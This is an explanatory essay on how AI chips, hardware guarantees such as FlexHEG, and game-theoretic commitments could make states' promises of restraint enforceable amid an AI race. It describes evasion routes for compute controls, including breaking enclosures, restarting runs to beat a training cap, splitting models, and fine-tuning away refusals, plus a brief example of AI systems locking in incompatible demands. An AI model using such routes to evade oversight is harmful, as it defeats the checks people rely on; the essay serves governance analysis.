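# Using AI systems and hardware to make states' promises enforce themselves

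## Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe, and what machinery might add

A self-enforcing commitment is a promise backed by a device that makes a breach physically impossible or punishes it automatically, so it does not depend on whether the promiser still wants to keep it. Researchers in AI policy have proposed using computer chips, AI systems and weapons to build such commitments between states. They mostly consider a situation in which one state, the leader, expects its AI to give it overwhelming military and economic power within a few years and tells its rivals that it will leave them alone. Each rival government must decide soon whether to believe this, because sabotage, a cyberattack or a missile strike on the leader's data centres might work this year and be hopeless in three years.

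Parts of this picture already fit the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that America leads and will keep leading. In November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. An agreement in those terms leaves open how either government would know that the other had broken it, or what it could do by then.

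### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on each side's chances of winning should be able to divide the stakes roughly in proportion to those chances and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. Part of the answer is that governments hide and exaggerate their strength, so they disagree about who would win. The other part is the commitment problem. A state cannot make others believe its promise because it will later be free, and perhaps tempted, to break it, and no court or police force stands above states to hold them to a deal.

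Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Ordinary partners can deter betrayal by threatening to stop cooperating afterward, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't carry out that threat.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same problem can make an early war tempting. Two states share a prize worth 1 a year, and each values a year at nine-tenths of the year before it, which makes the prize worth 10 in total. If they go to war, each side loses 1 from the fighting and the winner keeps the prize for good. The odds are even this year, but from next year on the leader would win nine times in ten.

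- If they fight now, each side can expect 4 (half of 10, less the cost).
- If they split the prize evenly for ever, each gets 5. Both prefer this to war.
- If the rival waits, then by next year fighting would be worth nothing to it (a tenth of 10, less 1). The leader can demand the entire prize and the rival will give way. Even if the leader hands over everything this year as a sweetener, waiting is worth only 1 to the rival.

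So the rival attacks, and each side ends up with 4 when it could have had 5. This happens even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength, and even if the leader is not especially greedy. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other has grown stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one condition behind several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. Bargaining fails when

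$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

$M_1$ is what the rising state could secure by fighting, $M_2$ is what its rival could, $B$ is the value of the whole prize if nobody fights, and $\delta$ is the weight on next year relative to this one. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side measures what peace would save. In the example, the leader could get 4 by fighting now and 8 by fighting next year, so the left side is 3.2, while peace saves only 2. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, which is why AI worries people who know this literature. A slow rise leaves time for a series of small adjustments, each acceptable to both sides.

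Under the same condition, the rival in the example does better to wait if war would inflict losses of 5 on each side instead of 1, and the losses in a nuclear war would be very large. But the example assumes that the most a rival can lose by waiting is its share of a prize. A government that expects its state to cease to exist may accept far higher risks.

As one way out, Fearon noted that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since doing so may avert an attack. He interpreted the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let others gain too, in this way.

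### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy, a policy they call restraint. They identify two difficulties that advanced AI makes worse.

The power shift problem is that whatever restrains a state today may not restrain it after it has become dominant. A fine that would hurt now could be trivial to an economy that AI has made many times larger, and a dominant state might not need other countries enough to care about trade sanctions or a ruined reputation. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out in an early paper on AI arms races that other states can punish nuclear cheating after it happens, but a state that secretly developed far superior AI might be able to withstand any later sanctions. Present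 good conduct is weaker evidence of future restraint for the same reason, since it shows how a government behaves while others can still constrain it.

The type shift problem is that a restrained state may become aggressive. Elections and coups can replace its leadership, and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. A rival can therefore be right about the present leadership's good intentions and still be in danger. Patell and Guest calculate how likely this shift must be for the rival to do better by fighting first. Let $p$ be the chance that a restrained leading state has turned aggressive by the time it holds the advantage, $c$ the rival's loss from fighting a preventive war now, and $V$ the rival's loss if the leading state later destroys or subjugates it. The rival's expected loss from waiting is $pV$, so it does better to fight whenever $p > c/V$. If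 subjugation would be ten times as bad as war, any chance above one in ten is enough.

Fearon's argument holds even if a state's motives never change, so type shift is an additional problem. Replacing a hawkish cabinet with a dovish one does little about either problem. A restraint would help if it kept its force as the leading state grew stronger and did not depend on who was in office.

### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

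All this assumes that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. Shulman and Armstrong gave the basic argument for expecting this. If AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed it up, a lead of a few months could become a lead of many generations of technology, which might let the leader safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's framework to AI far beyond human ability, estimates a more than 50% chance that a state with sole possession of such AI would gain this advantage.

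Fearon himself is much more doubtful. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, against a defender who can add decoys cheaply. Even with a perfect missile shield, bombs could still be smuggled in. He observes that North Korea has a tiny economy but is still quite secure against invasion, and it is not obvious that any amount of AI-driven growth elsewhere would change that.

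This is a strong argument that no leader could be confident of a clean first strike. Fearon grants, however, that AI could weaken deterrence given current forces and set off a costly and dangerous round of rearmament. The protection he describes also covers only states with nuclear weapons, and most states have none.

Patell and Guest also think it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is achievable. But the risk of war may depend more on what governments believe than on what is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to strike as one that is right. Mueller adds that China's leaders might not want to strike at all if they expect to copy American breakthroughs and use them better.

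Uncertainty can also help the leader. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course for one, or that it would use one against them. They may also expect to catch up later. Patell and Guest argue that, given such doubts, a promise need only be believable enough to keep a rival from fighting, and only for as long as the danger lasts. They think reassurance is much harder when rivals feel sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them.

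### Revealing, punishing and preventing

A mechanism can reveal what a state is doing, punish a breach, or make a breach impossible. A bank uses a camera for the first purpose, a forfeitable deposit for the second, and a time lock for the third. Proposals for AI often conflate these functions.

Revealing a state's conduct gives its rival evidence, ideally while the rival can still respond. But evidence alone does not restrain the state. If the state is already far ahead, proof that it broke its promise may come too late to be useful.

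Punishment makes a breach worth less to the leader. It is therefore subject to the power shift problem, because the penalty has to outweigh the gains of domination as the leader will see them later. Someone or something must also still be able to inflict the penalty.

Prevention means that the leader does something now that makes a later hostile act very hard or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. If it worked, a change of government would not matter. But rivals would have to be sure that the AI systems they know about are limited and that the leader has no others hidden away, and Patell and Guest regard both as difficult to verify. Prevention therefore needs revealing as well, because limits that rivals cannot inspect will not reassure them.

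A leading state that keeps growing stronger may find a way to switch off any such machinery. Its rival may also have to trust whoever designed the machinery, built it and holds its keys, instead of trusting the leading state's word.

### The technical ideas

AI chips are processors built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the calculations done on them. Many proposals start with compute because large data centres are hard to hide and their chips are hard to make.

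Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, software repeatedly runs examples or tasks through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can copy it, run it or train it further, and Patell and Guest note that further training can cheaply undo a model's learned refusals. A state could therefore show its rivals a well-behaved model and have an altered one the next day.

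Cryptography offers some help with this. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one character gives a different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A state could give its rivals the hash of a set of weights while keeping the weights secret, and an inspector could later check that the file in use is the same one. A digital signature shows who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In attestation, a device uses both tools to produce a signed statement about what software it is running or has run. It typically hashes the software and signs the hash with a key stored inside the chip. Rivals can trust the statement only as far as they trust that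 the key is still secret and that the chip was made honestly.

None of these tools shows how a model will behave. That is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as their designers intend, even in situations nobody tested. Patell and Guest say that getting models to reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved technical problem, because users keep finding ways around developers' restrictions.

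The proposals differ mainly in where they place the restraint. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would be a tamper-protected processor attached to an AI chip that could report on the chip's work or block computations that break agreed rules. Other schemes would let a state check a rival's data centre when neither trusts the other's chips. Treaty-following AI would obey its own government except where an order would breach a named treaty. An AI enforcer would be able to detect and punish breaches by any party. Under joint custody, chips or weights would work only with the consent of more than one state. A leading state might also keep some of its chips abroad as hostages, which it could lose if it broke its promises. Weapons might be designed to fire only in response to an attack, or a first strike could be made to trigger the automatic loss of the attacker's own assets. Patell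 and Guest class hostage chips, defence-only weapons and automatic penalties as speculative, and cite an estimate that FlexHEG could still need several years of development.

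## How large a penalty would hold back a dominant state

Hostage chips, automatic penalties and threatened reputations would all work by making a state lose heavily if it broke a promise. In the appendices to their paper, Patell and Guest use a small mathematical game, adapted from Fearon's and Powell's work, to calculate how large the penalty would have to be. It must be at least as large as the value of dominance to the leader, which is far more than governments usually stake on a promise. A rival that is unsure what it faces may settle for much less.

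### The game

The two players are the leader and its rival. The leader is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing from dominating the rival, or aggressive, meaning it would like to dominate the rival. Only the leader knows its type, but the rival knows the probability of each type.

1. The leader chooses a cost, $m$, to back its promise to leave the rival alone. It can choose zero.
2. The rival sees $m$ and decides whether to start a preventive war. War costs each side $c$ and ends the game, because the leader never gets its advantage.
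3. If there is no war, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage. It then either dominates the rival or holds back.

Dominance is worth $V$ to an aggressive leader. The rival loses $L$ if the leader dominates it, and $L$ is larger than $c$. (The earlier discussion of type shift used $V$ for this loss.) Peace without domination counts as zero for both. The examples below use invented numbers, with $V = 100$, $L = 100$, and a loss of 30 for each side in a war.

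### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state can make a statement of intent believable, which are to accept a loss now or to arrange to suffer one later if it does not follow through. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguished four kinds of loss by when the state incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct.

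- A state that ties its hands pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A president who publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty can expect anger at home and abroad after invading one.
- A state pays a sunk cost now, whatever it does afterwards. Quek's example is the expense of building a nuclear base in a foreign country to show a willingness to defend it.
- A state pays an instalment cost later, again whatever it does. Maintaining that base year after year is an example.
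- A state pays a reducible cost now and can make some of it back by keeping its word. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which cost money today but reduce a government's losses if it does go to war as it threatened. For a promise of restraint, the equivalent is a deposit that the leader recovers by leaving its rival alone.

The table gives an aggressive leader's payoffs in the game. For a restrained leader, set $V$ to zero.

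| Kind of cost | War | Leader dominates | Leader holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | $-c$ | $V-m$ | $0$ |
| Sunk | $-c-m$ | $V-m$ | $-m$ |
| Instalment | $-c$ | $V-m$ | $-m$ |
| Reducible | $-c-m$ | $V-m$ | $0$ |

### When the penalty is large enough

At the last step, an aggressive leader that has its advantage compares the payoffs in the two right-hand columns. If it has tied its hands or paid a deposit, dominating brings $V-m$ and holding back brings zero, so it holds back only if $m \geq V$, which in the example means a penalty of at least 100.

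Both types of leader would accept a penalty that large. Refusing it would convince the rival that the leader was aggressive and bring on a war in which the leader would lose 30, while a leader that keeps its promise loses nothing by accepting. The rival therefore learns nothing about which type it faces, but it is safe with either. Unlike a vow, a deposit adds to the leader's losses if the rival attacks anyway, because the leader loses the deposit as well as the 30 from war, or 130 in all.

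Sunk costs don't hold the leader back, because it has spent the money whether or not it dominates. Dominating still beats holding back by the full $V$, however large $m$ is. Willingness to pay doesn't reveal good intentions either, because an aggressive leader would pay any price that a restrained one would. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avert the war, while an aggressive leader would pay up to 130 because it would also get to dominate its rival later.

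Sunk costs can work better for threats than for promises of restraint, because a state that really means to fight for something usually values it more and will spend more to show it. When a state promises restraint, it has more to gain from being believed if its intentions are bad. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes the same difficulty for rising powers in general, since a hostile one does best to cooperate while it is weak. In the early 2000s China cooperated with American-led institutions, but American observers could not tell whether it did so because of its aims or because it needed to keep growing without opposition.

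Instalment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres as instalment costs. If the game is right, the expense of these measures does little to reassure anyone, so their value would have to come from what inspectors learn through them.

Quek tested how all four kinds of cost affect how believable threats are, in online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. This is mildly encouraging for schemes based on deposits, but the participants were members of the public judging threats to fight. A government judging a promise of restraint might react differently.

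### Telling the two types apart

So far, no penalty separates restrained leaders from aggressive ones. Patell and Guest find an exception if an aggressive leader also fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up and become dangerous. Call the cost of that fear $r$, and suppose that a restrained leader does not share it. An aggressive leader will then refuse the penalty, and accept war now, if two conditions hold:

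$$r \geq c \quad \text{and} \quad m \geq V + c$$

For an aggressive leader to refuse the penalty, war now must be at least as good for it as either leaving its advantage unused or dominating the rival and paying the penalty. If $r$ is 40, a penalty of 130 works. A restrained leader accepts it and an aggressive one refuses, so the rival can tell them apart. But the rival then fights the aggressive leader, so the test identifies a dangerous state without preventing war with it. Yoder notes a similar pattern across models of reassurance, in which the greediest states reveal themselves even when this provokes opposition that hurts them.

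The same fear raises the penalty needed to deter an aggressive leader. The leader now loses $r$ by holding back, so the penalty $m$ must be at least $V + r$. If $r$ is 10, the leader will accept a penalty of 110 and keep its promise. If $r$ is 40, no penalty will make it keep its promise, because it accepts any penalty below 130, waits and dominates anyway, and at 130 or above it prefers to fight at once.

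### When the prize grows and the penalty does not

Suppose the two states agree on a penalty of 100, which is just enough to keep the leader from breaking its promise. AI then makes dominance ten times as valuable to the leader, but the penalty stays the same. The leader now gains 1,000 by breaking the promise and loses 100 to the penalty, for a net gain of 900. To keep deterring the leader, the penalty would have to grow tenfold too. The original penalty will not reassure a rival that expects this change, even on the day the leader accepts it.

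The power shift problem most weakens penalties that depend on reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Fearon, quoted by Yoder, argued that leaders and circumstances change over long periods, so whoever breaks a promise suffers less embarrassment. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, because a state might prefer outgrowing its rivals peacefully to ruling them as a tyrant, but they do not expect it to be enough by itself.

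A government could try to increase the domestic penalty for attacking. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force, so that a surprise attack would also mean defying the legislature. The requirement would need to be worded carefully to cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and last only hours. A 2014 bill on war powers, which never became law, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week.

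Material penalties avoid some of this, because they don't depend on anyone being angry. For example, a third party could hold assets in escrow that the leader would forfeit if it broke its promise, and the amount could in principle grow with the leader's economy. It is unclear whether any government would put up assets worth as much as world domination.

### Why the rival need not be certain

Stopping an aggressive leader for sure requires $m \geq V$. The rival can do better by waiting even without that certainty. It loses 30 by fighting and 100 if the leader overruns it, so waiting is better whenever it puts the chance of being overrun below 30 percent. The model's numbers are invented, and this threshold does not predict what any government would do.

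Several doubts can lower that chance. Suppose the rival gives even odds to each of three things: that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the leader will get it if so, and that the leader would then use it against the rival. The chance of being overrun is 12.5 percent, and the rival waits. If the rival becomes certain that the leader would use the advantage, the chance rises to 25 percent, and the rival still waits.

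A penalty that is too small to stop every leader can help in the same way. The game has only two types of leader, but the same arithmetic works with more. Suppose the rival is sure that the leader will get its advantage, and thinks that dominance is equally likely to be worth 0, 40, 80 or 1,000 to it. With no penalty, three of these four leaders would attack, so the rival fights now. A penalty of 90 stops all but the leader that values dominance at 1,000, which cuts the chance of an attack to 25 percent and keeps the peace. But if all four values grow tenfold, a penalty of 90 stops none of the three, and the chance returns to 75 percent.

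Patell and Guest apply this threshold to type shift, which is a danger in their game only when the penalty is smaller than $V$. A penalty of 100 holds back a leader that was aggressive from the start, so it also holds back one that becomes aggressive later, unless the new government values dominance at more than 100. A large enough penalty would therefore deal with both type shift and power shift, which is a good reason to want a penalty that grows.

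### What the model leaves out

In the game, the leader always pays the penalty in full. A real leader might expect to escape it, perhaps by seizing back its deposit. If it thinks it has only a one in ten chance of having to pay, a penalty of 1,000 deters it no more than a penalty of 100 that it is sure to pay.

The example also assumes that war always stops the leader. If a preventive attack had only an even chance of working, and failure left the rival as exposed as before, the rival would do better to wait unless it thought the chance of being overrun was above 60 percent. An attack might also make the leader more vengeful, which would be another reason to wait.

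In the game, domination is a single act that everyone recognises. A real dominant state could instead take a little at a time, with each step too small to justify the full penalty. The players also know the stakes, whereas a real rival would have to guess how much dominance is worth to another country's leaders, and might guess too high or too low.

In the game, a restrained leader loses nothing by limiting its future choices. Yoder argues that real gestures of reassurance usually harm honest states too, because cutting forces or forgoing an efficient weapon leaves a state more vulnerable to third parties. Honest leaders may therefore offer only weak gestures, which dishonest ones can easily copy.

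Governments may also reason differently from the model's players. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers with no experience of such powerful AI may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They also point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. A real rival might ignore the danger for years and then panic, rather than moving smoothly from waiting to fighting as the odds change, as the model's rival does.

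### The cost of being able to bind oneself

A state that can make binding promises also gives others a reason to demand more promises. Patell and Guest raise this worry about the United States. A government that cannot bind itself can truthfully reply that a promise would be worthless, so others have little reason to press for one. It could no longer give that reply once AI systems and hardware could enforce its promises. Rivals might first ask for respect for their sovereignty, then for a say in the leading state's alliances. Patell and Guest suggest concentrating research on mechanisms suited to reasonable demands.

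In the game, the leader would concede anything worth less than 30 to avoid war, which gives some idea of how much a rival could extract. But once the leader has securely bound itself to restraint, the rival loses 30 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so threatening war for further concessions is a bluff. This is a reason for the leader to accept a narrow commitment early rather than hold it back as a bargaining chip. However, the rival may also be able to bind itself, and its threat would be credible if it visibly set its missiles to launch unless the leader conceded more.

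*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) notes that the ability to commit helps with threats as well as promises. Punishment and prevention can both serve an extortionist, who might arrange to lose something by backing down or make backing down impossible. A dominant state could use either method to threaten any country that tried to build its own advanced AI.

Leskelä gives a partly reassuring reply in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems. Leskelä observes that many ways of proving a commitment need the other side's help. A state that hopes to gain from a promise has reason to inspect the mechanism that enforces it, while the target of a threat may refuse to look. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because anyone can understand them from the outside. They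 work well for destructive threats but badly for complicated bargains, so the reassurance applies more to an elaborate inspection scheme than to a weapon with a tripwire.

Binding commitments can also cause a war that nobody intended. In an example from CLR's later *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource. Each learns of the other's commitment only after neither can back down. States would face a similar danger if making an unbreakable demand first gave a state an advantage, because each would have reason to hurry.

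Dafoe and colleagues ask whether devices that need every party's consent, as a contract does, might favour cooperation over coercion. Such a device would at least stop two states from separately locking in incompatible demands, and no state would willingly agree to be threatened. But consent protects states less well than it protects people, who can ask a court to cancel a contract they signed at gunpoint. No court could cancel a commitment that a leader accepted under threat of war.

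## Chips that check and enforce agreed rules

The most powerful models need so many AI chips that the chips are hard to hide, and only a few firms can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that governments can also restrict who buys the chips, and that the number of calculations gives a rough idea of what a model can do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that no state can yet make the most advanced chips alone. A state that wanted to replace restricted chips with unrestricted ones would therefore need time, which would give its rivals a chance to react.

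Human inspectors could check how a state uses its chips, but they would see some of its most valuable technology. The United States and China would struggle to find anyone they both trusted with that access. FlexHEG would instead have the processor attached to each chip do the checking and release only its conclusions. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of how this might work.

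### Inside the device

The first part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring an AI chip with an auxiliary computer, called the guarantee processor, and sealing both in an enclosure. The guarantee processor would have a published design, so that any government could study it and compare it with randomly chosen samples of the processor. This is more realistic for a small, simple processor than for a whole AI chip, which can have 80 billion transistors and whose design is a trade secret.

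In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the AI chip. The guarantee processor can read this traffic, stop it, or encrypt it so that only approved chips can use it. They prefer this to a monitor that only observes the chip from outside, because the chip's owner could more easily fool such a monitor by feeding it false readings. The interlock also doesn't depend on the AI chip's internal workings being secure, which would make the design easier to adapt to new chips.

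Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic to the wider network would use about 0.5 percent of the computing power of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Encrypting the much faster links between neighbouring chips would use about 3 percent, and encrypting all data moving to and from memory would use about 11 percent.

The cheapest place to put an interlock may be the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already swap one maker's card for another's, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security barrier. A card would not directly monitor traffic that stays inside a server, but it could read the chips' memory to recover some of the missing information.

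The enclosure stops the owner from cutting the guarantee processor out. Its walls could contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills or cuts through it. Sensors would detect this change, as well as lasers, radiation and abnormal temperatures, and a battery would keep them running when the power is off. If the sensors detected a breach, the device would erase its secret keys so that nobody could use them to sign false statements.

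It could also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest charging large capacitors during normal operation and discharging them into the chip, or building in thousands of tiny one-way switches that ruin the chip when they close. They also mention coating it with nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. Destruction matters if the chips are supposed to guarantee future conduct, because evidence of tampering may deter a state that wants to cheat in secret but won't deter one that has decided to break its promise openly.

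Building such an enclosure for AI chips is hard because each chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the walls have to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne also think a state could probably break the best enclosures available today, though they can't say what this would cost per chip.

### Proving a claim without revealing the model

A guarantee processor produces signed receipts for the work its chip has done. Suppose three chips contribute X, Y and Z calculations to a model. Their guarantee processors can combine the three receipts into one for X + Y + Z, then replace that receipt with a signed statement that the total was below some limit. A foreign government would see only this statement and a signature it can check. The weights, the training data and even the exact total would stay private.

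The receipts are of little use if the chip can issue false ones. The guarantee processor can guard against this by redoing a random sample of the calculations and comparing the results. A receipt can also include a hash of the data, so that a developer can later show an auditor exactly which files it used.

Proving that something did not happen is harder. Petrie and colleagues suggest accounting for all of a data centre's capacity. For example, if its chips could have done $10^{27}$ calculations in a year, and receipts for permitted work and idle time cover 99 percent of that, at most $10^{25}$ remain for anything secret. This works only for chips that other states know about and can't rule out a hidden data centre full of ordinary chips, so Aarne and Petrie also want states to monitor chip factories and keep a register of AI chips.

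### One training run under a cap

Suppose several states agree that nobody may train a model with more than $10^{26}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would reach the cap after about 29 days. Under the method that Petrie and Aarne sketch, the run would go roughly as follows.

1. The guarantee processors check that the chips have an unexpired licence and the current ruleset. If not, the chips don't run.
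2. The developer lists which chips will exchange data. The guarantee processors ask an outside system for permission and for the keys that let these chips read each other's messages.
3. Each chip switches off and on again to clear its memory, and its counter starts at zero.
4. During training, every message between chips carries a log of which chips have contributed to its contents and how many calculations each has done. The receiving chip's guarantee processor adds any new entries to its own log and keeps the higher number where both logs list the same chip.
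5. The guarantee processors keep adding up their logs. They block any operation that would take the total above $10^{26}$, so this run would halt on about day 29.
6. If the developer finishes earlier, it gets a signed certificate that the model stayed under the cap.

The log lists each chip separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With only a running total, chip A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Even with a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, compared with the gigabytes that chips normally send each other.

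A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model at the cap and loading it into a "new" run as if it were training data. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's explanation for large amounts of incoming data or proof that the data had existed for some time, such as three months. They calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$. The cap would then slow developers down rather than stop them. That may still help keep the peace, because a rival has less reason to attack if the balance of power shifts slowly.

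Another way around the cap is to train many models separately, each below the limit, and build a system that sends each question to the model that handles it best. The chips could not easily detect that each model is part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller models to make a weaker system, so a lower cap could partly counter this workaround.

### Simpler devices

Several devices would do less than FlexHEG but might be ready sooner.

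An operating licence is a signed permission that expires. Unless it is renewed, the chip stops working or does only basic tasks. This is more reliable than a remote off-switch that depends on a "stop" message, which the chip's owner could block. Short licences allow chips to be stopped quickly but are a nuisance to operators, while a three-month licence lets a chip run for up to three months after somebody decides to stop it. Licences can restrain a government only if someone else can withhold them. If the leading state issues its own, they control its companies but don't help its rivals.

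Location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted computer. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its key and answering from somewhere closer. In practice, the checks usually show only which country a chip is in. They could help catch smuggling, but a leader that trains a forbidden model in its own registered data centre would pass.

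Chips could also have limits on how many other chips they can work with. The guarantee processors would give decryption keys only to a fixed group of chips and restrict how much data leaves the group. Small groups could then be exempt from most other checks, because they couldn't train the largest models. Ansari names training spread over many sites as one of the main threats to controls on compute, and these limits would be especially vulnerable to it.

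There are also simpler ways to count calculations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that engineers use to find faults. Ansari considers these the cheapest option but the easiest to cheat, because software can reach them. Another proposal would scatter about 10,000 tiny off-switches across a chip, using less than 1 percent of its area. An attacker would have to defeat many switches, but no single sealed box would enclose them. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and FlexHEG-style enclosures for agreements between states.

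### What a leader could promise

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that such chips might support. In a balance-of-power guarantee, a state promises not to get too far ahead in AI. In a sovereignty guarantee, a state may get as far ahead as it likes but promises not to use AI in ways that threaten other states' independence.

The cap on training is a balance-of-power guarantee, and one of the easier ones to build. By itself it might not keep the balance for long, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and a state with more chips could run more AI systems to help find them. States could also cap the total number of chips in each other's data centres, which would need good tracking of chip sales and production but not FlexHEG. A cap on what models can do would be more direct, but would need tests that developers can't cheat.

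States could also share the best models. FlexHEG chips could let a rival run the leader's model privately on the rival's own hardware, without being able to copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader could not take the model back. This would be a major concession from a state that expected to win. A leader with more chips could still get more out of the same model. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc switch off much of the other's compute. Lagging states could use this power to pressure the leader to slow down or share.

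The leader would give up much less by offering sovereignty guarantees, such as a promise not to develop technology that defeats other states' nuclear deterrents. Some of this is ordinary arms control, like the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. Weapons that nobody has thought of yet are harder to cover, because the leader would have to open its entire research system to monitoring to show that it wasn't developing any. Aarne and Petrie think this might become less far-fetched if AI systems on FlexHEG chips eventually did most of the research, though it would still be very intrusive.

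The leader might instead promise to deploy only defensive weapons, apart from its existing nuclear forces. This would also protect states without nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone that runs on a language model trained to refuse offensive missions, with a FlexHEG chip to prove which model is on board. They call this one of their most speculative ideas. It is unclear whether an attack on missile launchers inside an enemy's territory would count as defence, or how to stop the drone's owner from swapping the chip when war breaks out.

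A leading state would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of the benefits of its AI. A lagging state has good reason to refuse, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it could be too far behind in technology and wealth to have much bargaining power. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. The commitment problem arises again here, because a sovereignty guarantee lets power shift and the rival has to trust that the limits will hold afterwards. A balance-of-power guarantee slows that shift. The sovereignty guarantee is also harder to check with a chip.

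### Why the rules are hard to write

A chip can count calculations more easily than it can recognise whether they are dangerous. Aarne and Petrie point out that enforcing a ruleset entirely on the chips would require a program that can tell whether any computation is dangerous. Often the computation alone doesn't provide enough information to decide. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws. The software's owner would run the same search to repair the flaws as an attacker would to exploit them. Similarly, a chip that steers a drone may be unable to tell whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

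This is a serious problem for promises of restraint, because a state that promises not to attack is making a promise about how it will use its AI, and much of that use happens after the results have left the chip. The same scientific model might help design a vaccine or a weapon, and the same planning system might run a port or an invasion.

Rules about technical quantities are more promising. A chip could limit the number of calculations, the amount of training data or the number of linked chips, or it could refuse to send a model's weights to a device that isn't on an approved list. Simple detectors might also recognise some kinds of dangerous biological data. It would be harder to tell what kind of training a developer is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs.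 But nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, and a developer who doesn't mind getting caught could keep altering a forbidden program until the classifier accepted it.

Chips that enforce rules are also limited because no program can reliably work out in advance what every other program will do. Petrie and Aarne would get around this by recording the operations a chip actually performs and checking the record as it grows. This helps establish things such as how much computing went into a model, but not what its owner wants it for.

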